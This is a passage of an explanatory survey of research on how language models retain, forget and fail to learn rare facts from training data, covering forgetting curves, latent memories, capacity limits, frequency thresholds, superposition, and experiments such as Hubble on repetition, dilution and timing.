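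Chang and colleagues call the decline a power law, but the formula they fit is logarithmic. The difference matters because a logarithmic decline reaches zero at a definite time, whereas a power law approaches zero without reaching it, so the gain would never disappear completely. A short stretch of data may not be enough to choose between such curves. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), a study of image-recognition networks, a power law fitted the forgetting data much better than an exponential curve did, but the exponential was more accurate on data held back from the fitting.

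The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single threshold. At the two later checkpoints, the 1-billion-parameter model had lower estimated thresholds than the larger model in every test. At the earliest checkpoint, its training was too unstable to make most of the estimates. For identical copies at the middle checkpoint, the smaller model's threshold was about 40 billion tokens, compared with 105 billion for the larger one.

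Reducing the batch size lowered the larger model's threshold to about 2.8 billion tokens. Much of that drop occurred because each step used a sixteenth as much text. The threshold in steps fell only from about 25,000 to 11,000. But if the same documents come in the same order, the number of tokens between two mentions of a fact is fixed, so larger batches give the model fewer steps in which to forget it.

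### What remains of a single exposure

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) followed the effect of one exposure for much longer in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and tracked ordinary training text through most of the first pass over the data, about 95,000 steps.

The difficulty is that models get better at predicting nearly all text as they train. A rise in a passage's log-probability may have nothing to do with having trained on that passage. Lesci and colleagues dealt with this using a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

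effect of the exposure = change for texts that training used − change for texts that it did not use

Both changes are measured from the checkpoint just before the exposure. If the log-probability of the trained texts rises by 50 and that of the untrained texts by 45, the exposure accounts for the difference of 5. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. It gives an average for a group of texts, not a result for each text.

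The average effect shrank after the exposure, then leveled off after about 25,000 steps. It was larger and lasted longer in the larger models, while the 70-million-parameter model retained no detectable effect. The leveling off does not fit a steady decline to zero and suggests that, at least in larger models, part of the effect of some texts outlasts the threshold that Chang and colleagues estimated. However, Lesci and colleagues measured long passages of ordinary text instead of isolated facts, and a small share of well-remembered passages could account for the average. For many of the groups, they could no longer detect any effect by the end of the first pass.

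The effect is much harder to detect in individual texts. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tested membership inference methods on texts from before and after step 97,000 in Pythia's training, when the models had been trained once on over 95% of the data. None of the methods did significantly better than chance on any model from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This is compatible with a real average effect, because some texts are much easier to predict than others, and those differences can hide a small gain in any single text but largely cancel out across thousands. But current methods usually cannot show that a particular page was in the data if training used it only once.

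### Text that seems forgotten and comes back

Other evidence suggests that forgetting can be less complete than it appears. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied passages that appeared once, early in the training of Pythia-1B and Amber-7B. To exclude simple repetitive text, they kept only passages that a standard compression program could not shrink below 80% of their length. They also removed passages that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with another training text.

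At each checkpoint, they gave the model the first 32 tokens of a passage and had it write the next 64, always choosing the most probable token. They then counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the true continuation into the model's version. This count, called the edit distance, is small for a nearly correct continuation, which an exact-match test would count as forgotten.

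The model never memorized most of the passages. For the rest, the distance between its output and the original text rose and fell between checkpoints with no overall trend, and the model regained passages about as often as it lost them. It failed to reproduce some passages at step 10,000 but got them nearly right a few thousand steps later, without training on them again. One was a product disclaimer from a blog. At step 10,000 the model departed from the disclaimer early and produced text about a teacher, while at step 15,000 it got a few words further before going wrong.

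The researchers suspected that the weights already contained these "latent" passages and that further training only made them recoverable. To test this, they chose passages that had needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps. They took the model from step 10,000 and added a small random number to every weight, repeating this 200 times with different random numbers. For each passage, they kept the best of the 200 attempts.

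The random changes to the weights brought back many of these passages, but not passages the model had never memorized or had not yet trained on. Sampling 200 continuations at each of four levels of randomness, with the weights unchanged, did not help. The latent passages had a noticeably lower loss than the others, even while the model failed to write them out.

That lower loss suggests how a passage can disappear from a model's output and later return. Suppose the correct next token has a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one has 0.32. A program that always picks the most probable token will pick the wrong one, and the rest of the passage may be wrong too. A slight shift in the weights can make the correct token the more probable one and restore the whole passage, even though the probabilities have barely changed.

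This also resolves most of the apparent conflict with Chang and colleagues, because the average gain can fade while a few passages persist. Chang and colleagues measured the average log-probability of facts, including those the model barely learned, over the first 1,500 steps of forgetting. Duan, Khona and colleagues looked at word-for-word output over tens of thousands of steps, and their noise experiment used a small group of passages chosen because they came back.

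The two studies disagree about the long run. Chang and colleagues' line falls steadily to zero, while Duan, Khona and colleagues think that later training acts on a memorized passage like random noise and does not steadily erase it. The leveling off in Pythia gives some support to the second view, at least for a minority of texts. The flat average in the latent-memory study is weaker evidence, since most of its passages were never memorized and so could not be forgotten.

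The model may also have seen the latent passages more than once, because the filter caught long exact matches but not near-copies. Besides the blog disclaimer, the published examples include an automatic message from a help channel for the Ubuntu operating system, which probably appears in many chat logs with different user names. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that calls for more study of how models change during training, report that apparent memorization from one exposure is often the reconstruction of a template or a common pattern. The comparison with unseen passages does not settle this, because the researchers did not select unseen passages that a later checkpoint could complete. A page about an obscure clockmaker, with no near-copies anywhere, may be much less likely to leave a latent memory than these examples suggest.

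### When in training the text arrives

A model may have almost no chance of retaining a text used at the very start of training. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on invented biographies that gave details such as each person's birthplace, university and employer. The models first learned general patterns, such as which cities were common. Their performance then plateaued, and they could not connect any particular person with the right details. They began to learn individual facts only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

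During the plateau, the models were developing the mechanism for recall. Language models have attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and feed-forward layers, which seem to store many of the associations. To learn that Marrand was born in Lisbon, a model must carry information from her name to the position where it predicts the city. Until it can do this, the training signal from predicting the wrong city reaches mostly irrelevant words instead of her name. The researchers tested this explanation by restarting training with attention patterns copied from a model that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared.

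Zucchet and colleagues conclude that data used before the end of the plateau leaves no facts in the final model. They could shorten the plateau by making some people appear more often than others in the training data, or by starting with a small group and adding everyone else later. Their models had only 44 million parameters, excluding embeddings, and trained only on biographies, so the results don't show how long the plateau would last in a large model. Chang and colleagues started from checkpoints that had already trained on about 170 billion tokens, probably well past any plateau, which may be why they saw no further improvement in effectivity.

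After this weak start, new text seems to affect models especially strongly for a time. Biderman and colleagues place this period 10 to 20% of the way through training and describe models as most "absorbent" then. They cite *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, in which Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested how easily one could identify texts from the latest 100 steps at different points in Pythia's training. Detection was close to chance at first, rose sharply within a few thousand steps, and then declined.

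That is reasonable evidence for an early peak, but the 10 to 20% figure is less secure. One pass over the data took roughly 100,000 steps, so a rise over a few thousand steps points to a somewhat earlier peak. The test also measured how well recent texts stood out from others, which is an indirect measure of how much the model learned from them. Duan, Suri and colleagues suggest that a model overfits more easily while it has seen little data relative to its size. Biderman and colleagues propose that the model's command of language, its remaining capacity and the other data competing for that capacity interact. Lesci and colleagues support a strong early effect more directly. They found that the immediate gain from an exposure was larger early in training than late, roughly in line with the learning rate.

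By the end of the first pass, Pythia had retained most from the final batches, not from the texts with the strongest immediate effect. Lesci and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate makes each new text count for more but also overwrites more of what came before. Later, when the rate is low, each text has a smaller effect, but less of that effect is overwritten and little training remains. An earlier study of Pythia had found that a text's position in training had no effect, but Lesci and colleagues used a finer measure than whether the model could recite the text. They advise developers to put text that a model should learn from without memorizing near the beginning of training. Hubble, a family of models trained with texts inserted at chosen stages, allows a more direct test of timing.

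Later training can make a model forget even a text it saw near the end of pretraining. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their finished models on biographies of new people, accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns stayed nearly the same, so the recall mechanism was probably intact. A simple network with no attention layers showed the same collapse, which suggests that new associations interfered with old ones in the feed-forward layers. Mixing some of the original biographies into the new data did not prevent the early drop, but it reduced the final loss.

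*In-Cell Learning* (2026) tested such reminders on a model that learned six sets of 500 facts one after another. Without reminders, the model retained 19.3% of its original recall of the first set after learning the last. When half of the training material for each new set came from earlier sets, it retained 84.8%. The first set benefited most because it returned in all five later rounds. Across all six sets, the model recalled 31.0% of the facts with reminders and 12.6% without them, compared with 61.2% when it trained on all 3,000 together.

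## Why limited capacity leaves rare facts unlearned

Reminders slow forgetting, but everything a model retains must still fit into a fixed number of parameters. A model's capacity is the amount of information, in bits, that it can hold about its training data. A fact may go unlearned because the model is full. It may also go unlearned when the model has plenty of room, because training can lower the average loss more by using that room for other text.

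### How many bits a model can hold

One bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. If Marrand could have been born in any of 200 cities, her birthplace carries log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. A model that gives "Lisbon" a probability of 1 holds all 7.6 bits. If the model gives it a probability of one half, its loss on that word (with base-2 logarithms) is 1 bit, so it holds 6.6. In general:

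bits learned = log₂(number of equally likely options) − remaining loss in bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used this kind of calculation to measure capacity. They trained models on invented biographies that gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. These attributes contained about 47.6 bits of information per person, not counting the name. They counted only the loss on names and attributes, because predicting a stock phrase such as "received mentorship and guidance" doesn't require any information about the person. For models with 1 million to 500 million parameters and up to 10 million people, capacity peaked at about 2 bits per parameter regardless of depth or width, and no model exceeded 2.3.

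At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined, but it is only 1.75 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the size of a modern pretraining corpus.

The figure also assumes 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter, and the network's design began to matter. Removing all the feed-forward layers made almost no difference at 1,000 exposures but reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5 at 100. Most facts about an obscure clockmaker get far fewer than 100 exposures, so even 1 bit per parameter may be too high an estimate for them.

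*How much can language models memorize?* (2026) gives a second, higher estimate of capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. To measure this, the researchers trained models on random strings, in which no token helps to predict another, so any improvement in predicting a string must come from memorizing it.

The two estimates differ mainly in what they include. Every token in a random string is information to memorize, so that measurement includes nearly everything the model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn English sentence patterns and connect each name to its attributes across many wordings, which takes up capacity that the 2-bit figure leaves out. Their formula also gives a lower bound, the fewest bits a model would need to reach the observed accuracy. The higher figure is therefore closer to a limit on raw storage, while the lower one is more useful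 for estimating how many facts a model can learn from ordinary sentences.

More training does not remove the limit. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) reports on models of 44 and 69 million parameters trained on a table of company information. Once the table exceeded a certain size, the models could not memorize more than 95% of it, even in 3,000 passes. In the study that produced the 3.6-bit estimate, models trained on larger and larger datasets memorized individual texts until their capacity was full. Beyond that point, they memorized less of each dataset's particular content and began to generalize.

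### Sudden jumps in recall

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that a model can fail to learn facts it has room for, even after many exposures, when those facts make up a small share of a larger training mix.

The researchers invented 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Each time a biography appeared in training, the program shuffled its five sentences and worded each one using one of five templates. The researchers mixed these biographies with FineWeb-Edu web text and trained models of various sizes from scratch on 32 billion tokens. They then gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether its most probable continuation was exactly right.

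The experiments trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on each of four data mixtures, in which biographies made up 10% to 40% of the data. The smaller models recalled almost nothing. Above a certain size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. This threshold was lower when biographies made up more of the data.

Changing the mixing ratio had a similar effect. A model with 70 million parameters scored near zero when biographies made up 10 to 25% of its training tokens, and its accuracy began to improve steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model trained on biographies of 1.28 million people had near-zero accuracy at mixing ratios up to 30% and 80% accuracy at 40%. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed the same kind of jump. The jump also appeared in the loss, so it was not an artifact of scoring answers as right or wrong.

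Longer training did not help. Gu and colleagues kept the mixing ratio at 20% and trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, 16 times as many as before. It trained on each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy remained near zero. The 410-million-parameter model did no better after four times the usual training, or about 200 exposures to each of its biographies.

At high mixing ratios, longer training can make up for fewer biographies. Halving the ratio roughly doubled the number of steps the smaller model needed to reach a given accuracy. As the ratio fell below about 40%, the number of steps rose much faster, and at 25% it was more than double what an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios predicted.

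The small model had enough capacity for the biographies but learned almost none of them. If each invented person carried about as many bits as one of Allen-Zhu and Li's, all 320,000 would total around 15 million bits. A model with 70 million parameters can hold 140 million bits at 2 bits per parameter, so the biographies would have taken up about a tenth of its capacity.

Simple skills can show the same pattern. The researchers took a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope of a line through two points. Models trained on a mix of this collection and web text learned to calculate slopes only when the model's size or the collection's share of the mix exceeded a certain threshold. The slope pages were a small part of the collection, so a model could learn from much of it and still miss that topic.

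### Where the threshold comes from

Gu and colleagues explain the jumps by treating a well-trained model as an ideal learner, one that reaches the lowest average loss possible with a fixed capacity of *M* bits. Such a learner uses capacity to store a fact only if that lowers the loss more than using the same capacity for what it can learn from web text.

Suppose a fact accounts for a share *f* of all the predictions in the training data. Storing one bit of it saves one bit of loss each time the fact comes up, so the average loss falls by *f*:

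gain from one bit spent on a fact = *f*

For web text, developers have found that the loss falls roughly as a power law as models grow:

web loss = *C* + *A* × *M*^(−α)

Here *C* is the loss that would remain in a model of unlimited size, *A* is a constant, and α determines how fast the loss falls. The gain from one more bit is the slope of this curve:

gain from one more bit spent on web text = α × *A* × *M*^(−(α+1))

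An exact calculation would multiply this by the share of web text in the mix, but that share is close to 1 when the facts are a small part of the data. The gain shrinks as *M* grows because small models are still learning patterns that help with nearly every sentence. Larger models have already learned these patterns, so they gain less from each additional bit.

An ideal learner stores the fact only if the first gain is larger than the second. The frequency at which the two are equal is the *threshold frequency*:

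threshold frequency = α × *A* × *M*^(−(α+1))

Extending the training run does not change *f*, because *f* is a share of the data. A run 16 times as long includes 16 times as many exposures to each biography, but also 16 times as much web text. This could be why 3,000 exposures were not enough.

The formula also explains why recall jumps. All the biographies appeared equally often, so using a bit to store any one of them lowered the loss by the same amount. An ideal learner therefore stores none of them below the threshold, and above it uses every additional bit for biographies until it has stored them all. Their 15 million bits fill only about 8 million parameters, so a modest increase in size takes the learner from storing none of the biographies to storing all of them.

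In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li drew seven eighths of the training tokens from "junk" biographies of 100 million other people, so many that the models had little chance to learn any of them. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the junk reduced the models' capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. With 1,000 exposures, that capacity was within a factor of 1.3 of its level with 100 exposures and no junk. Longer training helped here, perhaps because storing a junk biography that rarely or never recurs hardly lowers the loss, whereas learning more patterns from web text keeps lowering it. When the other seven eighths covered only 1,000 people, the capacity for useful facts did not fall, because a small set of facts takes up little capacity however often it appears.

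### What a larger model gains

To test the formula, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at very different rates and together made up 1% of the training data. For each model size, they found the most common group on which accuracy fell below 80% and used its frequency as the threshold. On logarithmic scales, the threshold fell in nearly a straight line as models grew, with an exponent of 1.152. The predicted exponent is α + 1, or about 1.283, based on a separate measurement of α from the loss on FineWeb-Edu that gave about 0.283.

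If a model becomes ten times larger, the predicted exponent lowers the threshold by a factor of 10^1.283, or about 19. The measured exponent gives 10^1.152, or about 14. The gap widens with each further step. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model with 1 billion parameters learns a fact only if the fact appears at least once per 10 million tokens:

| Parameters | Rarest fact learned, predicted exponent | Rarest fact learned, measured exponent |
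|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 million tokens | 1 in 10 million tokens |
| 10 billion | 1 in 190 million | 1 in 140 million |
| 100 billion | 1 in 3.7 billion | 1 in 2.0 billion |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 71 billion | 1 in 29 billion |

If 100 pages in a trillion-token corpus mention Marrand's birthplace, the fact appears once per 10 billion tokens, and only the largest model in the table would learn it. If only one page mentions it, no model in the table would. Learning it would then take about 8 trillion parameters under the predicted exponent, or 22 trillion under the measured one.

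The same page can therefore be weakly represented in one model but stably represented in a larger one trained on the same data. Developers often test data on small models because it is cheaper. Gu and colleagues warn that when a dataset is a small part of the mix, such a test may give almost no information about what a larger model would learn from it.

### How rare features share space or get none

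The formula gives the value of each bit but does not show how a network divides its limited capacity. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network takes in a list of numbers called features, which stand for properties that may or may not be present. It compresses the list into fewer numbers and is trained to reconstruct the original from them. Training reduces the squared error, giving more weight to features that the researchers marked as more important.

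In one case, the network had to compress five features into two numbers. Each feature can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. Unless two arrows are at right angles, their features interfere, meaning that the presence of one distorts the reconstruction of the other. When all the features were present all the time, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own direction. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon. Elhage, Hume and colleagues use *superposition* to mean storing more features than the network has dimensions.

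A case with two equally important features and a single number shows why rarity helps. The network can store one feature as a positive value and the other as a negative value. Its last step turns negative results into zero, so it reconstructs either feature perfectly when the other is absent. It makes errors only when both are present. Suppose each feature is present with probability *p* and, when present, takes a random value between 0 and 1. Then:

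cost of ignoring one feature ≈ *p* ÷ 3

cost of storing both in the same space = *p*² ÷ 3

If each feature is present 10% of the time, making two features share capacity causes a tenth as much error as ignoring one. If each is present 1% of the time, sharing causes a hundredth as much, because the chance that both are present at once falls much faster than the chance that each is present.

But rarity also makes a feature less useful to store. Ignoring a feature increases the training loss in proportion to *p*, so the network gains almost nothing by storing one that appears once in a million examples. When space is crowded and no opposite direction is free, a rare feature must lie close to common ones, and each time a common feature is present, it partly activates the rare one by mistake. The harm from these false signals depends on how often the common feature appears, while the benefit of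 storing the rare feature depends on how often the rare one appears. The network can learn to ignore weak signals, which reduces the false ones but also weakens the rare feature. If the harm still exceeds the benefit, the training loss is lower when the network doesn't store the rare feature at all.

The toy networks received ready-made, independent features, and it is unclear whether a language model stores one person's birthplace as a feature of this kind. But the networks do show that ordinary training, and not only an ideal learner, can produce a model that stores some features together and leaves others out completely.

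### Learning more facts from less data

If frequency determines whether a model learns a fact, discarding some facts can help it learn the others. At a fixed mixing ratio, removing half of the biographies doubles how often each remaining one appears, which may make them frequent enough for the model to learn.

Gu and colleagues tested this with 1.28 million biographies and a 410-million-parameter model. When they used all the biographies at mixing ratios up to 30%, the model's accuracy stayed near zero. At 30%, its average score on general tests also fell by about 2 percentage points, more than the researchers considered acceptable. They then discarded biographies at random:

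| Share of biographies kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | near zero |
| 62.5% | near zero |
| 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 23.5% |

The percentages are evidently shares of the full set, including the people the researchers had discarded. If so, the model trained on a quarter of the biographies learned nearly all of that quarter. The best result is equivalent to learning all the facts about about 510,000 people, while the model trained on the full set learned almost nothing. When the researchers kept 62.5% of the biographies instead of 56.25%, the model again learned almost nothing.

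Random discarding also worked on real text. The team collected Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people, with ten paraphrases of each, and continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mix that was 10% biographies. Keeping a random half of the biographies quadrupled the number of facts learned. The team also tried keeping all the biographies and adding very short entries that gave only a name, a birth date and an occupation. These entries took up few tokens, so each fact appeared considerably more often. When the added entries totaled 30% of the original biographies' length, the model learned 20 times as many facts.

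*Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that when the training data contains more facts than a model can hold, the model gets fewer facts right than its capacity allows. The shortfall is larger when a few facts are very common and many are rare, as in most real text.

Suppose a model has room for half the information in a set of birthplaces, each of which is one of 200 cities. It could store half of the birthplaces completely and answer half of the questions correctly. It could also store half of the information about every birthplace, which would narrow each one down to about 14 cities and let it guess right about 7% of the time. By the formula for bits learned, both have the same average loss, so the training objective does not favor the first, and many facts can end up weakly represented.

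To address this, Ye and colleagues use the model's loss during training to select facts, limiting their number and evening out how often they appear. According to the plain-language summary of *Cram Less to Fit More*, the method skips facts that take up space but can't be learned and emphasizes rare facts that the model can learn. On partly synthetic data, this raised accuracy to the capacity limit. The team also trained a 110-million-parameter model from scratch on Wikipedia text with labeled facts. It memorized 1.3 times as many facts with their selection as with standard training, matching a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on all the data.

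Feldman had earlier shown that a learner can lose accuracy by not memorizing rare examples. That still holds here, but a model with limited capacity cannot memorize them all. Selection only changes which facts it misses. If the method drops the Marrand page, her birthplace goes from weakly represented to omitted.

### General rules take up space too

Facts also compete with general rules for capacity. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the information a model retains about its training data into three parts, which must all fit within the same capacity. The first is information about general rules. The second is information about *atomic facts*, which do not follow from any rule. The third, *excess memorization*, is information about which true statements were in the training data, and it adds nothing to what the model knows about the world.

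Their main result concerns a model that has to accept every true atomic fact and reject as many false ones as possible. It applies when false statements greatly outnumber true ones, as with birthplaces, where each person has one right answer and many wrong ones. The false-positive rate is the share of false statements that the model accepts. With information measured in bits, the result is:

false-positive rate ≥ 2^(−*b*)

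where *b* is the capacity left for each atomic fact after subtracting the minimum needed for the rules and for excess memorization. With 8 bits left per fact, the model must accept at least 1 false statement in 256. If learning more rules uses up 3 of those bits, the minimum rises to 1 in 32. A model that is good at general patterns can therefore still accept "Marrand was born in Vienna", and becoming more cautious does not solve the problem. A stricter standard for accepting statements would also make it reject some true ones.

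The researchers tested the idea on small models that learned made-up relations between entities. Some facts were atomic, such as who someone's father is. Others followed from a rule, such as that a father's mother is a grandmother. The researchers kept the number of facts of each kind fixed but increased the number of rules from 16 to 256 and then 6,400. At a given model size, more rules led to more false positives on atomic facts, though the effect was smaller in larger models. Adding more facts that follow from rules did not always help, and small and medium-sized models generally did best with a balanced mix of the two kinds.

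These experiments support the direction of the effect but not its size, because the researchers did not measure how many bits each kind of information took up. Their bound also gives only the minimum error rate, and ordinary training may produce a considerably higher one.

### How far the threshold applies to real models

It is hard to count how often a fact appears in a commercial model's training data, so Gu and colleagues used a Wikipedia page's monthly views as a stand-in. Using about 14,000 questions from PopQA, a test built from a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, they looked for the popularity above which a model answered at least 60% correctly. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, this threshold generally fell as a power of model size. But the slope differed between families, and page views are only a rough guide to how often web pages state a particular fact.

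The theory also describes an ideal learner, which real training only approximates. It leaves out the learning rate, the order of documents and forgetting between exposures. It assumes that the facts and the web text share no information, whereas real pages about clockmakers overlap with many others. Most of the controlled experiments used models with at most 410 million parameters, so applying the measured exponent to a model with hundreds of billions is a long extrapolation.

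The invented biographies also have the same format, appear equally often and are equally hard to learn, so they all cross the threshold together. Natural long-tail data mixes facts of very different frequency and difficulty, so Gu and colleagues expect the jump to be less visible for a varied source such as Wikipedia, even if each fact still has a threshold. A gradual improvement in a model's overall score could be made up of many small jumps.

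Forgetting is an alternative explanation for the same failures. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) tested models on the atomic numbers of the chemical elements. A standard model with 1.4 billion parameters got only 17% right for the 20% of elements that appeared least often in its data. A version with a large bank of additional parameters, divided by topic, got 83% right for the same elements. For each document or question, this version loads only the relevant part of the bank, which is about 10% of the model's size.

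Pouransari and colleagues attribute the standard model's failure to updates from unrelated documents, which overwrite rare facts. In their design, the parameters for a topic change only when the model trains on similar documents. A simple lack of room cannot explain the failure, since storing the atomic numbers of all 118 elements takes fewer than 1,000 bits. But the threshold theory could also explain the improvement. Rare elements appear much more often in the documents that update the chemistry parameters than in the corpus as a whole, and facts about them no longer compete for space with everything else on the web. The design changes both the competition for space and the amount of interference, so the experiment cannot show which one kept the standard model from learning the rare elements.

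## How repetition, dilution and wording affect what is retained

Facts that appear often in a corpus tend to differ from rare ones in other ways. They may be shorter, easier to guess or worded in more ways, so comparing common and rare facts cannot show what repetition does by itself. Researchers can isolate its effect by randomly choosing which texts a model trains on and how many times. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) did this with models of up to 8 billion parameters, far larger than those in most controlled studies of memorization.

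### Copies inserted at random

The eight main Hubble models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. Each combination of model and corpus size has a standard model and a "perturbed" one, which was trained on the same data plus texts inserted between ordinary documents. The inserted texts included passages from books and Wikipedia, invented biographies, court records, chat logs and benchmark questions. Each text was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Together, the copies made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and they did not reduce the models' general abilities.

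The texts that drew zero are the control group. They are the same kind of text as the others, and the researchers could test the same model on both. To keep the counts accurate, the researchers removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the longer texts and dropped short texts that already appeared word for word in the corpus.

More copies led to stronger retention in nearly every test, and the larger models needed fewer of them. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised average accuracy on questions from PopQA, which tests factual knowledge, and from HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense. With 16 copies of an invented biography, the 8-billion-parameter model could supply a missing detail nearly every time if the prompt contained most of the rest.

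### The same copies in a larger corpus

The 500-billion-token corpus contained the same copies of the inserted texts among five times as much other text. Retention rose more slowly with the number of copies on almost every task. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend dilution to developers who have sensitive data in their corpus. Dilution is a problem for anyone who wants a model to learn the Marrand page, because adding unrelated documents can weaken what the model retains of the page even if nobody removes a copy.

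Dilution makes a text less frequent and moves its copies further apart. The shorter run took 48,000 training steps, so 16 copies came about 3,000 steps apart on average. In the longer run of 238,500 steps, the average gap was nearly 15,000. Competition for capacity and forgetting between exposures would both weaken retention in the longer run. Because the experiment changed frequency and spacing together, its results cannot separate the two explanations.

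### Copies early or late in training

Wei and colleagues also trained six 1-billion-parameter models with all the copies confined to one half or one quarter of training. When the copies came in the first quarter, the final model had not memorized the texts, but when they came in the last quarter, it had memorized more than a model whose copies were spread over the whole run. The copies were equally bunched in both cases, so the difference comes from their timing.

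The model forgot early texts after it stopped seeing them, even when it had seen them hundreds of times. Across checkpoints, the log-probability of Wikipedia passages with 256 copies rose while copies were still appearing in training, peaked when they stopped, and then declined.

This result qualifies the idea that models absorb text especially well early in training. The "absorbent" period that Biderman and colleagues describe falls within the first quarter of training, and whatever the Hubble models absorbed then was no longer detectable at the end. However, Wei and colleagues call their tests lower bounds, so they could have missed traces like the latent passages in Pythia. They also ran the timing experiment only on the smaller model size, and larger models usually forget more slowly.

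### Four copies or sixteen

The number of copies a model needs to retain a passage depends on how retention is measured. Wei and colleagues measured the model's average loss on the Wikipedia passages and also tested whether, given the first 50 tokens, it would write the next 100 exactly. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the effect on loss was significant at 4 copies, but the effect on exact reproduction was not significant until 16.

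The gap is expected because the loss averages over all the tokens, so small improvements on many of them add up, while exact reproduction fails at the first wrong token. If a model had a 95% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, it would get 100 in a row right only 0.6% of the time. At 99% per token, it would succeed 37% of the time. A model can therefore get much better at predicting a passage before a word-for-word test shows any improvement.

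A multiple-choice question is a more sensitive test of retention than exact reproduction because the model only has to rank the right answer above a few alternatives. If two answers are nearly tied, a tiny gain can change the model's choice. This is probably why a single copy could raise accuracy on HellaSwag and PIQA.

### One biography, unequal details

Each invented biography in Hubble gave a person's nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and a long identification code. These details appeared the same number of times in training, but the models retained some better than others.

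Email addresses were easy to recover with every kind of prompt. When the prompt gave only a name and nationality, the models picked the right occupation from a list less than half the time, even for biographies with many copies. Their accuracy on the other details approached 100%. They could write out the identification code when the prompt included the rest of the biography, but not from the name alone. With short prompts, details that came later in the biography were generally harder to generate, perhaps because other details had always come in between during training.

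Some of the details also needed little memorization, since even the standard models, which had never seen the biographies, could often guess a nationality from a name. If Marrand's page gave her nationality, birthplace and trade, a model might guess her nationality without the page, learn her birthplace from it and fail to learn her trade, so judging the page as a whole would hide these differences.

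### Many wordings instead of exact copies

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the exact copies of each biography with paraphrases, so a biography that would have appeared 64 times in the same words appeared in 64 different versions. With the whole surrounding biography in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases chose the right detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. When the prompt contained only the name, the paraphrase model did better on biographies that were repeated many times. Varied wording seems to have tied the details to the person more than to the neighboring sentences. The benefit depended on model size, and the 1-billion-parameter paraphrase model could not generate the details in these tests.

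On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, models trained on reworded questions and their answers scored at chance on the original questions. The standard 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text scored 28%, where chance is 25%, so these models may have been unable to use the multiple-choice format.

Exact repetition can even make a model less accurate when the same content is tested in a different format. WinoGrande is a test in which a model decides which of two people or things a sentence refers to. When examples from it were inserted into the training data as multiple-choice questions, models became less accurate on the fill-in-the-blank versions as the number of copies rose. The models had learned the exact text without learning the answer in a form they could use elsewhere.

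In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) used invented events to study how wording affects learning. For each event, they generated a structured list of facts and a set of documents in the style of news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries, social media feeds and corporate documents. They then trained existing models further on a mix of 5% fictional text and 95% web text. Models trained on the lists improved least at answering questions about the events, even though their training repeated the lists more often than other models' training repeated the documents. A terse statement of a fact is therefore not necessarily the easiest for a model to learn from.

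When the share of fictional text was 50% or 100%, the models seemed to memorize the wording without any period of learning to generalize. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the conditions that favor verbatim memory may differ from those that favor factual memory. They also warn that some of the improvement on the questions could come from familiarity with the general style of the fictional data.

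### Frequency in ordinary corpora

Before such experiments were possible at this scale, researchers mostly counted how often facts appear in real corpora. In the best-known early study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues estimated how often a corpus covered a question by counting the documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer. Accuracy rose with the count for models of up to 176 billion parameters. They reported causal as well as correlational evidence, and estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the data. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues published the PopQA benchmark. Later studies, including Hubble and the work of Gu and colleagues, used it to test models on facts of varying popularity.

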